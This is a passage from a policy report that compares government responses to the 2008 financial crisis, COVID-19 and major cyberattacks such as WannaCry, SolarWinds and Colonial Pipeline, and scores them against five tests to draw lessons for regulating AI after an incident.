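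Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has nearly the opposite worry, that bad crisis laws are too hard to get rid of. She argues that legislators who want re-election have to act during a crisis, before anyone understands what caused it, so they adopt proposals that advocates had already written for other purposes. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. Its rules on audit committees had been around for years, and there was little evidence that they prevented bad audits. She thinks the 848-page Dodd-Frank Act repeated the mistake, and that Congress left so many rules to agencies partly so that it could blame them if things went wrong.

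Romano and Coffee disagree even about how quickly the government relaxed Sarbanes-Oxley. The act made companies pay auditors to check their internal controls, which was expensive for small firms. Coffee says Congress and regulators quickly cut this requirement back, while Romano says it took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms. They are describing the same period but differ on whether to count regulators' early concessions. On Dodd-Frank, each is partly right. As Romano would predict, Congress has never repealed the act, but its strength depended on rules that agencies could delay, soften or never write.

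The charge about ready-made proposals has some merit. Elizabeth Warren had called for a consumer finance agency in 2007, before the crash, and Congress created one in 2010. But an old proposal can still be suitable, and Warren's was aimed partly at reckless mortgage lending. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American financial laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that advocates rarely got their ideas through without substantial changes. It also finds that close elections and even a bank merger, not only crises, have set off major legislation. Romano (2024) has since reported a statistical link between crises and financial legislation, and found that crisis laws have a different regulatory impact from others, though neither result shows that the crisis laws were worse.

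Her remedy is a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless Congress renews it. If she is right, this would clear away mistakes, but if Coffee is right, it would let the industry get rid of a good law by persuading Congress to do nothing. Mistaken laws and industry lobbying both look like real dangers for AI, whose risks nobody understands well and whose developers are rich. A reasonable compromise would be a clause that forced Congress to review the law but left it in force in the meantime.

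### Divided politics after a crash

Another explanation for slow reform is that crises leave governments politically weaker and so less able to pass reforms. *Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) compared politics in the five years before and after financial crises in 70 countries. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 percentage points, from an average of 56%, and the opposition's share rose by 8 points. The comparison includes governments that came to power after the crisis, so voters were not simply punishing whoever had been in charge. Parliaments also split into more parties.

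Whether this blocks reform is less certain. Mian and colleagues used seven indexes of financial policy, each running from 0 to 1. Policies did change after crises, but usually by much less than 0.1. By comparison, adopting the first Basel agreement would count as a change of about 0.33. But the indexes measure how free markets are, so deregulation in one country after a crisis could cancel out tighter rules in another. The researchers also looked for large changes in either direction, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real increase in reform. In a 2012 version, Mian and colleagues wrote that polarisation "results in legislative stalemate", but a year later they called the evidence on gridlock "less clear-cut".

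Given the dates, the American case fits their theory. Dodd-Frank passed while one party held the presidency and large majorities in Congress. Four months later that party lost the House, and Congress has passed no comparable financial reform since. The theory also helps explain why banks, which were better organised than homeowners, got far more help. In 2009 about a quarter of American mortgages were larger than the value of the home, and many economists thought that cutting those debts would speed up the recovery.

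### Rescue and reform by the five tests

| Test | Rescue | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes. Fed loans took days, and Congress's money took 18 days from Lehman's failure | Partly. The law took 22 months, the Volcker rule five more years |
| Binding | Yes for the government's guarantees, but banks did not have to lend the money on | Yes, where regulators finished the rules |
| Aimed at the cause | At the cause of the panic, but not of the bad lending | Capital rules yes; the Volcker rule doubtful |
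| Large enough | Yes for the banks, no for homeowners | Disputed |
| Lasting | Meant to be temporary | Higher capital has lasted; other parts have eroded |

The rescue provided excellent relief, but it may have made another crisis more likely because lenders learned that the government would probably save the largest firms. Lenders therefore have less reason to avoid lending to those firms when they are risky.

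The reform is harder to judge. Even Coffee concedes that the trading banned by the Volcker rule did not cause the crash. The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* goes further, arguing that Dodd-Frank did not solve systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down others. It says that when regulators limited large banks' loans for private equity deals, lenders outside the banking system took over the business dollar for dollar. That is a serious objection to rules that cover only banks, but it does not make the banks' extra capital worthless. On balance, the capital rules pass all five tests when judged against the danger of large banks failing, although "large enough" is the least certain. Dodd-Frank as a whole does not pass all five.

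AI has no equivalent of the Fed, which could act under a 76-year-old law and had its own money and staff who could negotiate all weekend. House members saw the consequences of their vote on the evening news on September 29, but legislators who voted down an AI bill usually would not. Slow reform would also do more harm, because AI changes faster than banking. Banks were still much the same kind of business when the Volcker rule took effect, five years after Congress passed it. Over five years, even the slower of Barnett's two rates would cut the number of chips needed to train a given AI model from 100,000 to about 400.

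## COVID-19: late action, emergency powers and strained institutions

In 2020 most governments closed much of their economies six or seven weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that tracks outbreaks, raised the formal alarm over COVID-19. By comparison, American officials had six months between the near-failure of Bear Stearns and the collapse of Lehman Brothers. A few governments acted before the WHO's alarm or soon after it. Most waited, then produced some of the fastest relief on record.

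### From the first reports to the first strong measures

On December 30, 2019, health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day and alerted all governments on January 5, according to *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's members requested and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response conducted. The virus's genetic sequence was public by January 11.

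On January 14 WHO relayed a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people, though it also told reporters that limited spread was possible. The same day, China's national health officials warned in a closed conference call of a major public health event, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*. Six days later, Chinese experts confirmed on television that people were infecting one another. Wuhan locked down on January 23.

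WHO's committee of outside experts split evenly that day over whether to call the outbreak an international emergency. Several members thought they had too little information to declare one, given that the system had no intermediate level of alert, according to WHO (2020). The director-general declared the emergency on January 30, when there were 98 cases and no deaths outside China. The committee said countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Many governments took concerted action only in March, after WHO had started calling the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal meaning under its rules.

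| Country | First confirmed case | Early or strong measures | COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | January 21 | Checks on flights from Wuhan from December 31; epidemic command centre opened January 20 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | January 20 | Officials asked companies for tests on January 27 and approved the first on February 4 | 18 |
| New Zealand | February 28 | Border closed March 19; lockdown March 25 | 5 |
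| Italy | January 30 | Flights from China stopped January 31; national lockdown March 10 | 1,200 |
| United Kingdom | January 31 | Advice to avoid contact March 16; lockdown March 23 | 1,100 |
| United States | January 21 | Limits on travel from China February 2; national emergency March 13 | 1,100 |

Italy and the United States restricted travel from China early, but they were not testing widely enough to see that the virus was already spreading at home. New Zealand locked down two days later than Britain, but it had about 200 known cases and Britain had more than 6,000. So the date mattered less than how far the virus had spread by then. Geography also helped the early movers, since Taiwan and New Zealand are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed.

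The Independent Panel compared 28 countries and found that those which recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better. It chose the countries partly to include good, middling and bad death rates, then looked for what the successful ones had in common, which can make ordinary practices look like causes of success. Still, the panel plausibly explains why other countries delayed. Most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain.

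Several of the governments that acted early had already experienced a warning shot. SARS, a related virus, killed 774 people in 2003, mostly in East Asia, and Taiwan set up a national command centre for epidemics the following year. After MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. These outbreaks were much smaller than COVID-19, and the reforms they prompted were in place when it arrived.

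Canada had the same warning but benefited less from it. SARS killed 44 people there, and the government created a national public health agency in 2004. But in 2019 the agency began requiring senior approval for alerts from its outbreak-detection network, which then stopped issuing them. By the end of 2020, about 400 people per million in Canada had died of COVID-19.

### The cost of a week in Britain

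Baroness Hallett, chair of Britain's public inquiry, summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late" in her November 2025 statement, *Module 2 Report*. Like the Independent Panel before her, she called February 2020 "a lost month". Ministers knew that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, but they relied partly on misleading assurances that Britain was well prepared.

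Hallett's best-known finding is that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to July 1 by 48%, or about 23,000. It rests on *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, a study for which Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modeled how the virus spread through England's regions and care homes. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibody surveys, then reran the epidemic with different lockdown dates. The model estimated 48,600 deaths with the actual lockdown date, 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier (plausible range 15,900 to 38,400), and 132,800 with one a week later. Because infections were growing exponentially, waiting another week would have added more than three times as many deaths as locking down a week earlier would have prevented.

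In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the inquiry's executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" this reduction, which hid the estimate's uncertainty. The regulator also checked with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, that the simulation had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier, so the reduction of 23,000 deaths cannot be attributed to the legal order alone. The inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week too late. Critics quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* warned against treating models as historical verdicts.

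The regulator's second point matters more than the choice of verb. The statistician Simon Wood has argued from the dates of deaths that infections in Britain were already falling before March 23. If he is right, voluntary changes in behavior caused much of the decline, and an earlier legal order by itself would have saved fewer people. A second model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved both voluntary and compulsory measures earlier. It estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths by June 1 and could have shortened the lockdown from 69 days to 35. The two models support the view that earlier action of some kind would have saved many thousands of lives, but they don't show how much of it needed to be compulsory.

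*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) raises a broader doubt about whether the restrictions saved life on balance, since large economic shocks have shortened lives in the past. Each year of life they saved also cost far more than the £30,000 that Britain's health service usually accepts for a new drug. This is a serious argument against long lockdowns but a much weaker one against testing and contact tracing in February, which would have cost comparatively little. Hallett thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, and South Korea never had a national lockdown.

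Britain's governments then repeated the mistake despite having far better information. Scientists had predicted a second wave, and in September 2020 they advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. England introduced weaker restrictions instead, then entered a second national lockdown on November 5. Scotland avoided one that autumn by using strict local measures. The four governments did learn in 2021, when they delayed the end of restrictions after the Delta variant appeared so that more people could get vaccinated. But they had no detailed plan for a variant that escaped the vaccines. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, more than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, and a more severe variant would have been disastrous.

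### Governments as casualties

The virus also weakened the governments responding to it by infecting their leaders and senior officials. Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister, tested positive on March 27, four days after announcing the lockdown, and spent three nights in intensive care in April. The foreign secretary deputised for him. The health secretary tested positive on the same day as Johnson, and the chief medical officer had symptoms. Iran's deputy health minister fell ill in February, a day after playing down the outbreak at a press conference. Eswatini's prime minister died in December.

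Leaders may not act decisively even after a danger has threatened them personally. Johnson came close to dying of COVID-19 in April and still did not order the circuit-breaker lockdown in September.

Sri Lanka and North Macedonia dissolved their parliaments for elections and then postponed the elections, which left both countries without a sitting parliament for months. Britain's Parliament passed a long emergency law in four days and began its Easter recess early. England's lockdown regulations took effect before Parliament had voted on them.

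In the United States, the problems began with testing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and started sending kits to state laboratories in early February. Within days, many of the laboratories found that one component gave false results even on clean water. Investigators later blamed contamination and a design fault. Hospitals and universities could have used their own tests, but under the emergency declaration each test now needed federal authorisation. Regulators relaxed this rule on February 29. By then South Korea had tested more than 60,000 people, while American public laboratories had run only a few thousand tests. Although the emergency did not cause the faulty component, it made the whole country's testing depend on one laboratory working in a hurry, and emergency law blocked the alternatives.

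Britain stopped most testing outside hospitals on March 12 because it had too little capacity. That summer the country's most senior civil servant told Johnson that the health department was "neither structured nor resourced for a public health crisis of this magnitude", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023* (2023). In August the government announced it would abolish Public Health England, the agency running much of the response, so its staff spent the second wave preparing for a reorganisation. Hallett also found that Johnson's government had largely bypassed the Cabinet and had "a toxic and chaotic culture" at its centre. Some of these weaknesses predated the pandemic, so it is hard to say how much damage the crisis itself did.

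### Rule by decree

On March 30, 2020, Hungary's parliament passed an emergency law that gave Viktor Orbán's government what the New Statesman (2021) called "near-limitless power to rule by decree", with no end date. The law also suspended by-elections and made spreading false information that hampered the response punishable by up to five years in prison. In April the government used one decree to redirect half of political parties' public funding to the pandemic response, and another to take a Samsung factory's taxes away from an opposition-run town.

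Parliament ended this state of emergency in June, as Orbán's defenders had said it could. But at the same time it passed a second law that made a health emergency easier to declare, and Orbán was again ruling by decree that November. In 2022 his government cited the war in neighbouring Ukraine as the new justification. The law probably changed less than it seemed to, because Orbán's party already had the two-thirds majority it needed to pass almost anything, and its main effect was to let the government avoid open debate.

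Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, looked for such abuses in 144 countries between March 2020 and June 2021. They worked for V-Dem, an institute in Sweden that measures democracy around the world, and counted seven kinds of violation:

- discrimination
- breaches of rights that no emergency can suspend
- abusive enforcement
- measures without a time limit
- limits on the legislature
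- official disinformation
- restrictions on the media

V-Dem gave each country 0 to 3 points for each kind of violation, added them up and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1 (V-Dem Institute, 2020). A country needed a score of 0.35, about a third of the possible points, to count as a major violator.

| Period | No violations | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–June 2020 | 17 | 31 | 59 | 37 |
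| April–June 2021 | 34 | 49 | 42 | 19 |
| Each country's worst quarter | 13 | 30 | 57 | 44 |

The number of major violators fell by about half within a year, so most governments did not keep all the emergency powers they had taken. Courts helped in some countries. Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had shut parliament illegally, and parliament reopened. But in El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detentions, and his allies removed the judges in May 2021.

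The index doesn't show how much of this the pandemic caused. About two-thirds of the moderate and major violators were already non-democracies. V-Dem recorded major limits on the media in 98 countries, but its scorers considered the general state of the press even where they found no specific incident, so the figure includes some older repression. Still, 35 democracies, including the United States and Belgium, committed moderate or major violations in at least one quarter.

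V-Dem found no relationship between violations of democratic standards and COVID-19 death rates, according to Democracy Digest's *Excessive use of emergency powers and limitations of media freedoms*. This weakens the defence that harsh measures saved lives. Governments that silence journalists can also hide deaths, so the violators may have done worse than their figures suggest. South Korea and Taiwan kept deaths low without abandoning democratic standards.

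### Trillions within weeks

Congress passed three relief laws in March 2020. The first, signed on March 6, provided $8.3 billion, mostly for the health response. The second, signed on March 18, provided paid sick leave and free testing and cost about $190 billion. President Trump signed the third, the CARES Act, on March 27, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. It was worth about $2.2 trillion, three times what Congress had approved for the banks in 2008, and it passed the Senate 96 to 0. The act gave most adults $1,200, which about 80 million people had received by mid-April, and gave unemployed workers an extra $600 a week.

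The government's response was one of the largest and quickest to any crisis. Although unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020, the share of Americans in poverty, counting government benefits, fell from 11.8% in 2019 to 9.1% in 2020.

The laws worked largely because the government already had ways to deliver money. The tax agency had people's bank details, and every state had an unemployment office. Some of those offices ran on software so old that it could not calculate a percentage of each worker's wages, so Congress chose a flat $600. The politics were also easier than in 2008. Voters had blamed bankers for the crash, but nobody could blame laid-off workers for the virus. The government borrowed the money, and almost everyone gained something at once, which delayed the public's recognition of the costs. Downs expected that recognition to end public enthusiasm.

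Spending relief money quickly led to fraud and poor targeting. The Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programmes came to between $100 billion and $135 billion. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that only about a quarter to a third of the money in a loan programme for small businesses went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

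### Operation Warp Speed

The American vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, was as fast and far cheaper. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, and had committed about $18 billion to it by the end of the year. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on December 11, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest previous development of a new vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

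A company normally finishes its trials before it pays for a factory, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running, so the government would lose the money if a vaccine didn't work. The trials kept their usual stages, though some overlapped. The government also backed six vaccines based on three technologies. If each had a hypothetical 30% chance of success, independent of the others, the probability that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. The true chances were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same protein. The programme also guaranteed sales. Pfizer, which made the first authorised vaccine with the German company BioNTech, turned down development money but accepted an order for 100 million doses at $1.95 billion.

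Researchers had studied the coronavirus spike protein since SARS and MERS, so government scientists and Moderna could settle on a vaccine design two days after the new virus's genetic sequence came out. The solution existed before the crisis, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows.

Warp Speed had released about 64 million doses by January 2021, well short of its target of 300 million. It was still very good value. The programme cost roughly 1% of one month's American output, which was about $21 trillion a year. Britain started vaccinating before the United States, on December 8, 2020. Estimates of the lives that COVID-19 vaccines saved worldwide range from 2.5 million by 2024 to more than 14 million in the first year alone, depending on the method.

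Under this programme, the government paid companies to make something they wanted to sell. After an AI incident, it could set up an equivalent programme for AI defences. But limits on frontier models would require companies to give up something they want to sell, so money and guaranteed orders would help much less.

### Preventing the next pandemic

Very early in the pandemic, on February 24, 2020, China's legislature banned the trade and eating of most wild land animals, a possible source of the virus. Prevention elsewhere came later and was weaker. The virus's unresolved origin also made prevention harder to target, because governments should look first at markets and farms if the virus jumped from an animal, but at research if it escaped from a laboratory.

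In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress provided only a fraction of it. In 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemics, which had almost no staff by mid-2025. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Warp Speed's first two successful vaccines had used the same technology. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022. WHO and the bank had estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in outside funding, but the fund awarded only about $885 million in its first two rounds.

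The United States published stricter rules for research on dangerous pathogens in May 2024, to take effect a year later. The day before they were due to start, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China. He also paused such federally funded research at home until officials had written a stricter policy, but they missed his 120-day deadline. These restrictions go further than Soares might have expected in 2022, but they came five years after the pandemic began, and cutting off federal money does not stop laboratories with private or foreign funding.

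In 2024, WHO's members agreed on changes to the International Health Regulations, including a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". This might prompt action from governments that ignored the declaration of January 2020, but it doesn't give a committee the lower level it may want while the evidence is thin.

They also negotiated a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The World Health Assembly, which comprises all WHO members, adopted it on May 20, 2025, a year after the original deadline. Negotiators finished only by postponing the hardest part to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return manufacturers would set aside part of their output for WHO to distribute. In a pandemic, the target is 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments that participating companies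 make, with at least half of that donated. Poorer countries want a firm guarantee because rich ones bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, but countries with large drug industries are wary of one.

Countries can't ratify the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The annex was due in May 2026, but on May 1 WHO (2026) announced that its members needed more time. In September they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that delegates saw progress but agreed there was no reason to rush. In November a French diplomat joined the leadership of the talks, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan,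 2026). *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) gives the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after the first reports from Wuhan.

The United States will not be part of the bargain. Trump first gave notice of leaving WHO in July 2020, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office, citing WHO's mishandling of the pandemic, and it took effect in January 2026. His complaint has some basis. The Independent Panel also found the alert system too slow, and thought WHO could have told countries in early January 2020 to assume that the virus was spreading between people. But the American government lost most of February 2020 after WHO had issued its highest alert, and leaving WHO does nothing to speed up the next alert or the response to it.

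### How the response measures up

By the five tests, economic relief succeeded in almost every country that could afford it. It was fast, backed by law and large enough to matter, and it did not need to last. Operation Warp Speed also targeted the disease directly. Containment in 2020 failed the test of promptness in most of Europe and the Americas, although the measures governments eventually took were binding and enormous.

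Prevention efforts since 2020 fail most of the tests. The Pandemic Agreement is not in force. The American rules on research are narrower than the danger they address and have depended on who is president. Spending was small compared with the trillions of dollars in damage, and some of that funding is already gone. China's ban on eating wild animals is the best candidate for decisive action, but it still allows them to be traded for fur and medicine, and nobody knows whether it addresses the pandemic's cause.

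Conditions for prevention were in some ways better than they would be after an AI incident. Scientists identified the virus within two weeks, the danger was obvious to everyone by April, and no industry made money from outbreaks the way AI companies make money from models. The disease also hurt all of the world's rival powers.

The laws that Taiwan and South Korea passed after SARS and MERS come closer to passing all five tests than anything governments have done since COVID-19. They were in place within a few years, dealt with the weaknesses those outbreaks had exposed and still worked when a far more dangerous virus arrived. But each country could test travellers and trace infections on its own territory without anyone else's consent. No government can protect its residents that way from an AI system that a company trains and runs abroad.

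## Major cyberattacks and the rules that followed

Malicious software crosses borders even more easily than a disease does. Governments have also had much more practice responding to it than to serious reactor accidents or pandemics, which tend to come decades apart. Five large cyberattacks between 2017 and 2024 showed that hospitals, ports, government departments and phone networks depend on software that outsiders can break into.

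| Attack | Harm | Public attribution | First binding measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; English hospitals cancelled some 19,000 appointments | North Korea, by the US government after seven months | US sanctions on a North Korean programmer and his employer, after 16 months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion in damage worldwide | Russia, after nearly eight months | US sanctions on Russian military intelligence, after nearly nine months |
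| SolarWinds, disclosed December 2020 | Spies inside nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies | Russia, "likely" after three weeks and firmly after four months | Order to federal agencies to disconnect the software, the same day |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Fuel deliveries to much of the East Coast stopped for six days | DarkSide, a criminal group, after three days | Security directive for critical pipelines, after 20 days |
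| Salt Typhoon, disclosed September 2024 | Spies inside at least eight US communications companies; data taken from more than a million people | China, by the US government after about a month | Security ruling for phone and internet carriers, after less than four months; withdrawn in November 2025 |

### Two attacks through one flaw

WannaCry was ransomware, which scrambles a computer's files and demands money to unlock them. It spread by itself between Windows computers through a flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found and kept secret for spying. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it by May 12, when the attack began. A British researcher stopped most of the spread that day by registering a web address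 he had found in the code, which turned out to work as an off switch.

NotPetya came 46 days after WannaCry and used the same flaw. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it escaped into the networks of foreign companies that did business in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Installing the fix would not have protected everyone, because NotPetya could also steal passwords and use them to reach patched computers. Still, many organisations had not installed it in the six weeks since WannaCry, even though that attack had made the danger widely known.

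The sanctions that followed punished the attackers but required nothing of organisations with unprotected computers. European security rules for hospitals, power companies and other essential services took effect in May 2018, but they came from a directive the EU had adopted in 2016, before either attack.

The SolarWinds attack led to better-targeted measures. Russian spies inserted code into an update of network-management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Five months after the disclosure, President Biden ordered federal agencies to tighten their own security and to buy software only from suppliers that followed secure development practices. The purchasing rule addressed the way the spies had got in, but it applied only to suppliers that wanted to sell to the government. According to Just Security's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt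 Typhoon* (2025), an order issued under the next president in June 2025 removed the requirement that suppliers submit proof that they followed these practices.

### The pipeline directives

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline found that criminals had locked its business computers. They had used a leaked password to an account that had no second login check. The company shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared the attackers would reach the systems that control the pumps and valves. Filling stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and the authorities later recovered about half of it.

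The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued a binding directive on May 27. Congress had put it in charge of security for all transport, including pipelines, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023), a notice from the Department of Homeland Security, sets out the emergency power that TSA used. TSA can skip the usual notice and public comment if its head decides that a rule must be issued immediately to protect transport security. The rule lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies it. The board ratified the May 27 directive on July 3.

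TSA had held this power for almost 20 years but had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency's pipeline security branch had at one point shrunk to a single employee. TSA could act within three weeks because it already had this power, but it used the power on pipelines only in response to an attack.

The first directive made the companies report incidents within 12 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defence agency. They also had to appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any time and assess their own weaknesses within 30 days. A second directive, issued on July 19, listed specific protections and required a response plan and a yearly outside review. TSA sent it directly to the companies and kept it from the public.

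Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022) recounts the industry's objections that TSA had acted hastily, without consulting it, and that the second directive was too prescriptive. In The Record's *TSA unveils updated cybersecurity regulations of oil and gas pipelines*, one expert called the directive "an alphabet soup of buzzwords". Operators asked for more than 380 exceptions, according to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022). The directives covered only about 100 companies, so each made nearly four requests on average.

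They had a point, because a rule might give every operator the same number of days to install a security fix. An office computer can restart overnight, but restarting the equipment that runs a pump may mean stopping the pipeline. TSA relaxed the deadlines for fixes in December 2021 and extended the time for reporting incidents to 24 hours in May 2022. In July 2022 it replaced the list of protections with four results that operators had to achieve (TSA, 2022). Each operator could choose its own methods, but it needed TSA to approve its plan and had to test its defences regularly.

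One of the four required results was that control systems keep running safely when hackers have broken into the office network. If Colonial had been confident of that in 2021, it might not have needed to stop pumping fuel. The revision therefore looks more like a correction than a retreat, although its value depends on how well TSA checks the plans. It is also relevant to Romano's worry that bad crisis laws are hard to get rid of, because the second directive expired after a year and TSA had to reconsider it. The pipelines had binding rules in the meantime. TSA kept renewing the directives and proposed permanent rules in November 2024.

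TSA issued similar rules for railways and aviation, but other industries had no regulator with the same power. When the Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, three states and two water industry groups sued. A court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October. Just Security reports that in a 2024 assessment, the agency found serious weaknesses in nearly 100 drinking water systems.

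### A reporting law still without a rule

Congress tried to cover critical infrastructure as a whole with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on March 15, 2022. SolarWinds and Colonial had raised concerns that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major attacks, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The act requires companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but these requirements take effect only once CISA has written a rule defining who must report and what counts.

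Congress gave CISA two years to propose a rule on reporting cyber incidents and another 18 months to finish it, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published the proposal in April 2024, missed the final deadline in October 2025 and set a new date of May 2026. Then a lapse in its parent department's funding forced it to cancel meetings with industry planned for March and April, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) reported. CISA held the meetings in June and sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The rule was still under review on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA had just improved its reporting form, but most companies still didn't have to use it.

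CISA's missed deadlines explain only part of the wait, because CIRCIA would not have bound anyone until three and a half years after it passed even if CISA had met them all. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, and many of them asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. Mistakes like those in the second pipeline directive would have been far more expensive at that scale. But requiring companies to report attacks takes much less tailoring than requiring them to redesign their networks, and TSA had pipeline companies reporting within weeks. Congress could have required a simple report immediately and let CISA refine the details later.

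CISA has also become weaker while writing the rule. Around 1,000 workers have left, roughly a third of the staff it had at the start of 2025, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). In September 2026 the agency was about to fill hundreds of vacancies, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). The Trump administration's cuts and a budget dispute caused the damage, so this is not a case of a cyberattack disrupting an institution, but it leaves the government less able to respond to the next crisis.

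### The review board that never finished

Biden's order in response to SolarWinds also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Up to 20 officials and private experts would study major attacks and recommend improvements. The order required the board to begin with SolarWinds, but PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the board's first assignment was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool. The board never published a review of SolarWinds.

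The board could not compel anyone to give evidence or follow its advice, but it could embarrass a powerful company. In 2024 it found that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate.

The board had barely begun to investigate Salt Typhoon when the new administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. In Axios's *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate, and a former member expected any successors to start almost from scratch. By July the administration had appointed no successors, according to Just Security. In CyberScoop's *‘Whatever we did was not enough’*, Jamil Jaffer, another dismissed member, said he would have pressed the board to examine what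 the government knew about the hackers and when. By comparison, the Kemeny Commission took six months to produce a thorough and unflattering account of the regulator's conduct at Three Mile Island.

A president created the board by executive order, so the next president could remove its members without Congress's approval. Australia set up a similar board in May 2026 under a law passed in 2024, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board established* (2026). Abolishing the Australian board would take another law, though a government could still leave its seats empty.

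### The telecoms ruling

Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, broke into the networks of phone and internet companies and may have stayed in some of them for years. Some of the largest companies first learned of the campaign from a newspaper. The hackers collected data on many people, including presidential candidates. Officials said the hackers could locate millions of people and record phone calls, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

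Officials told CyberScoop that before the attack they had lacked the authority to order the companies to improve their security. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the companies, tried to find that authority in a 1994 wiretapping law. The law requires phone companies to prevent unauthorised interceptions through their equipment. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office, the FCC ruled, with immediate effect, that the law required companies to keep intruders out of their whole networks. It said companies were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords, adding a second login check and fixing known flaws.

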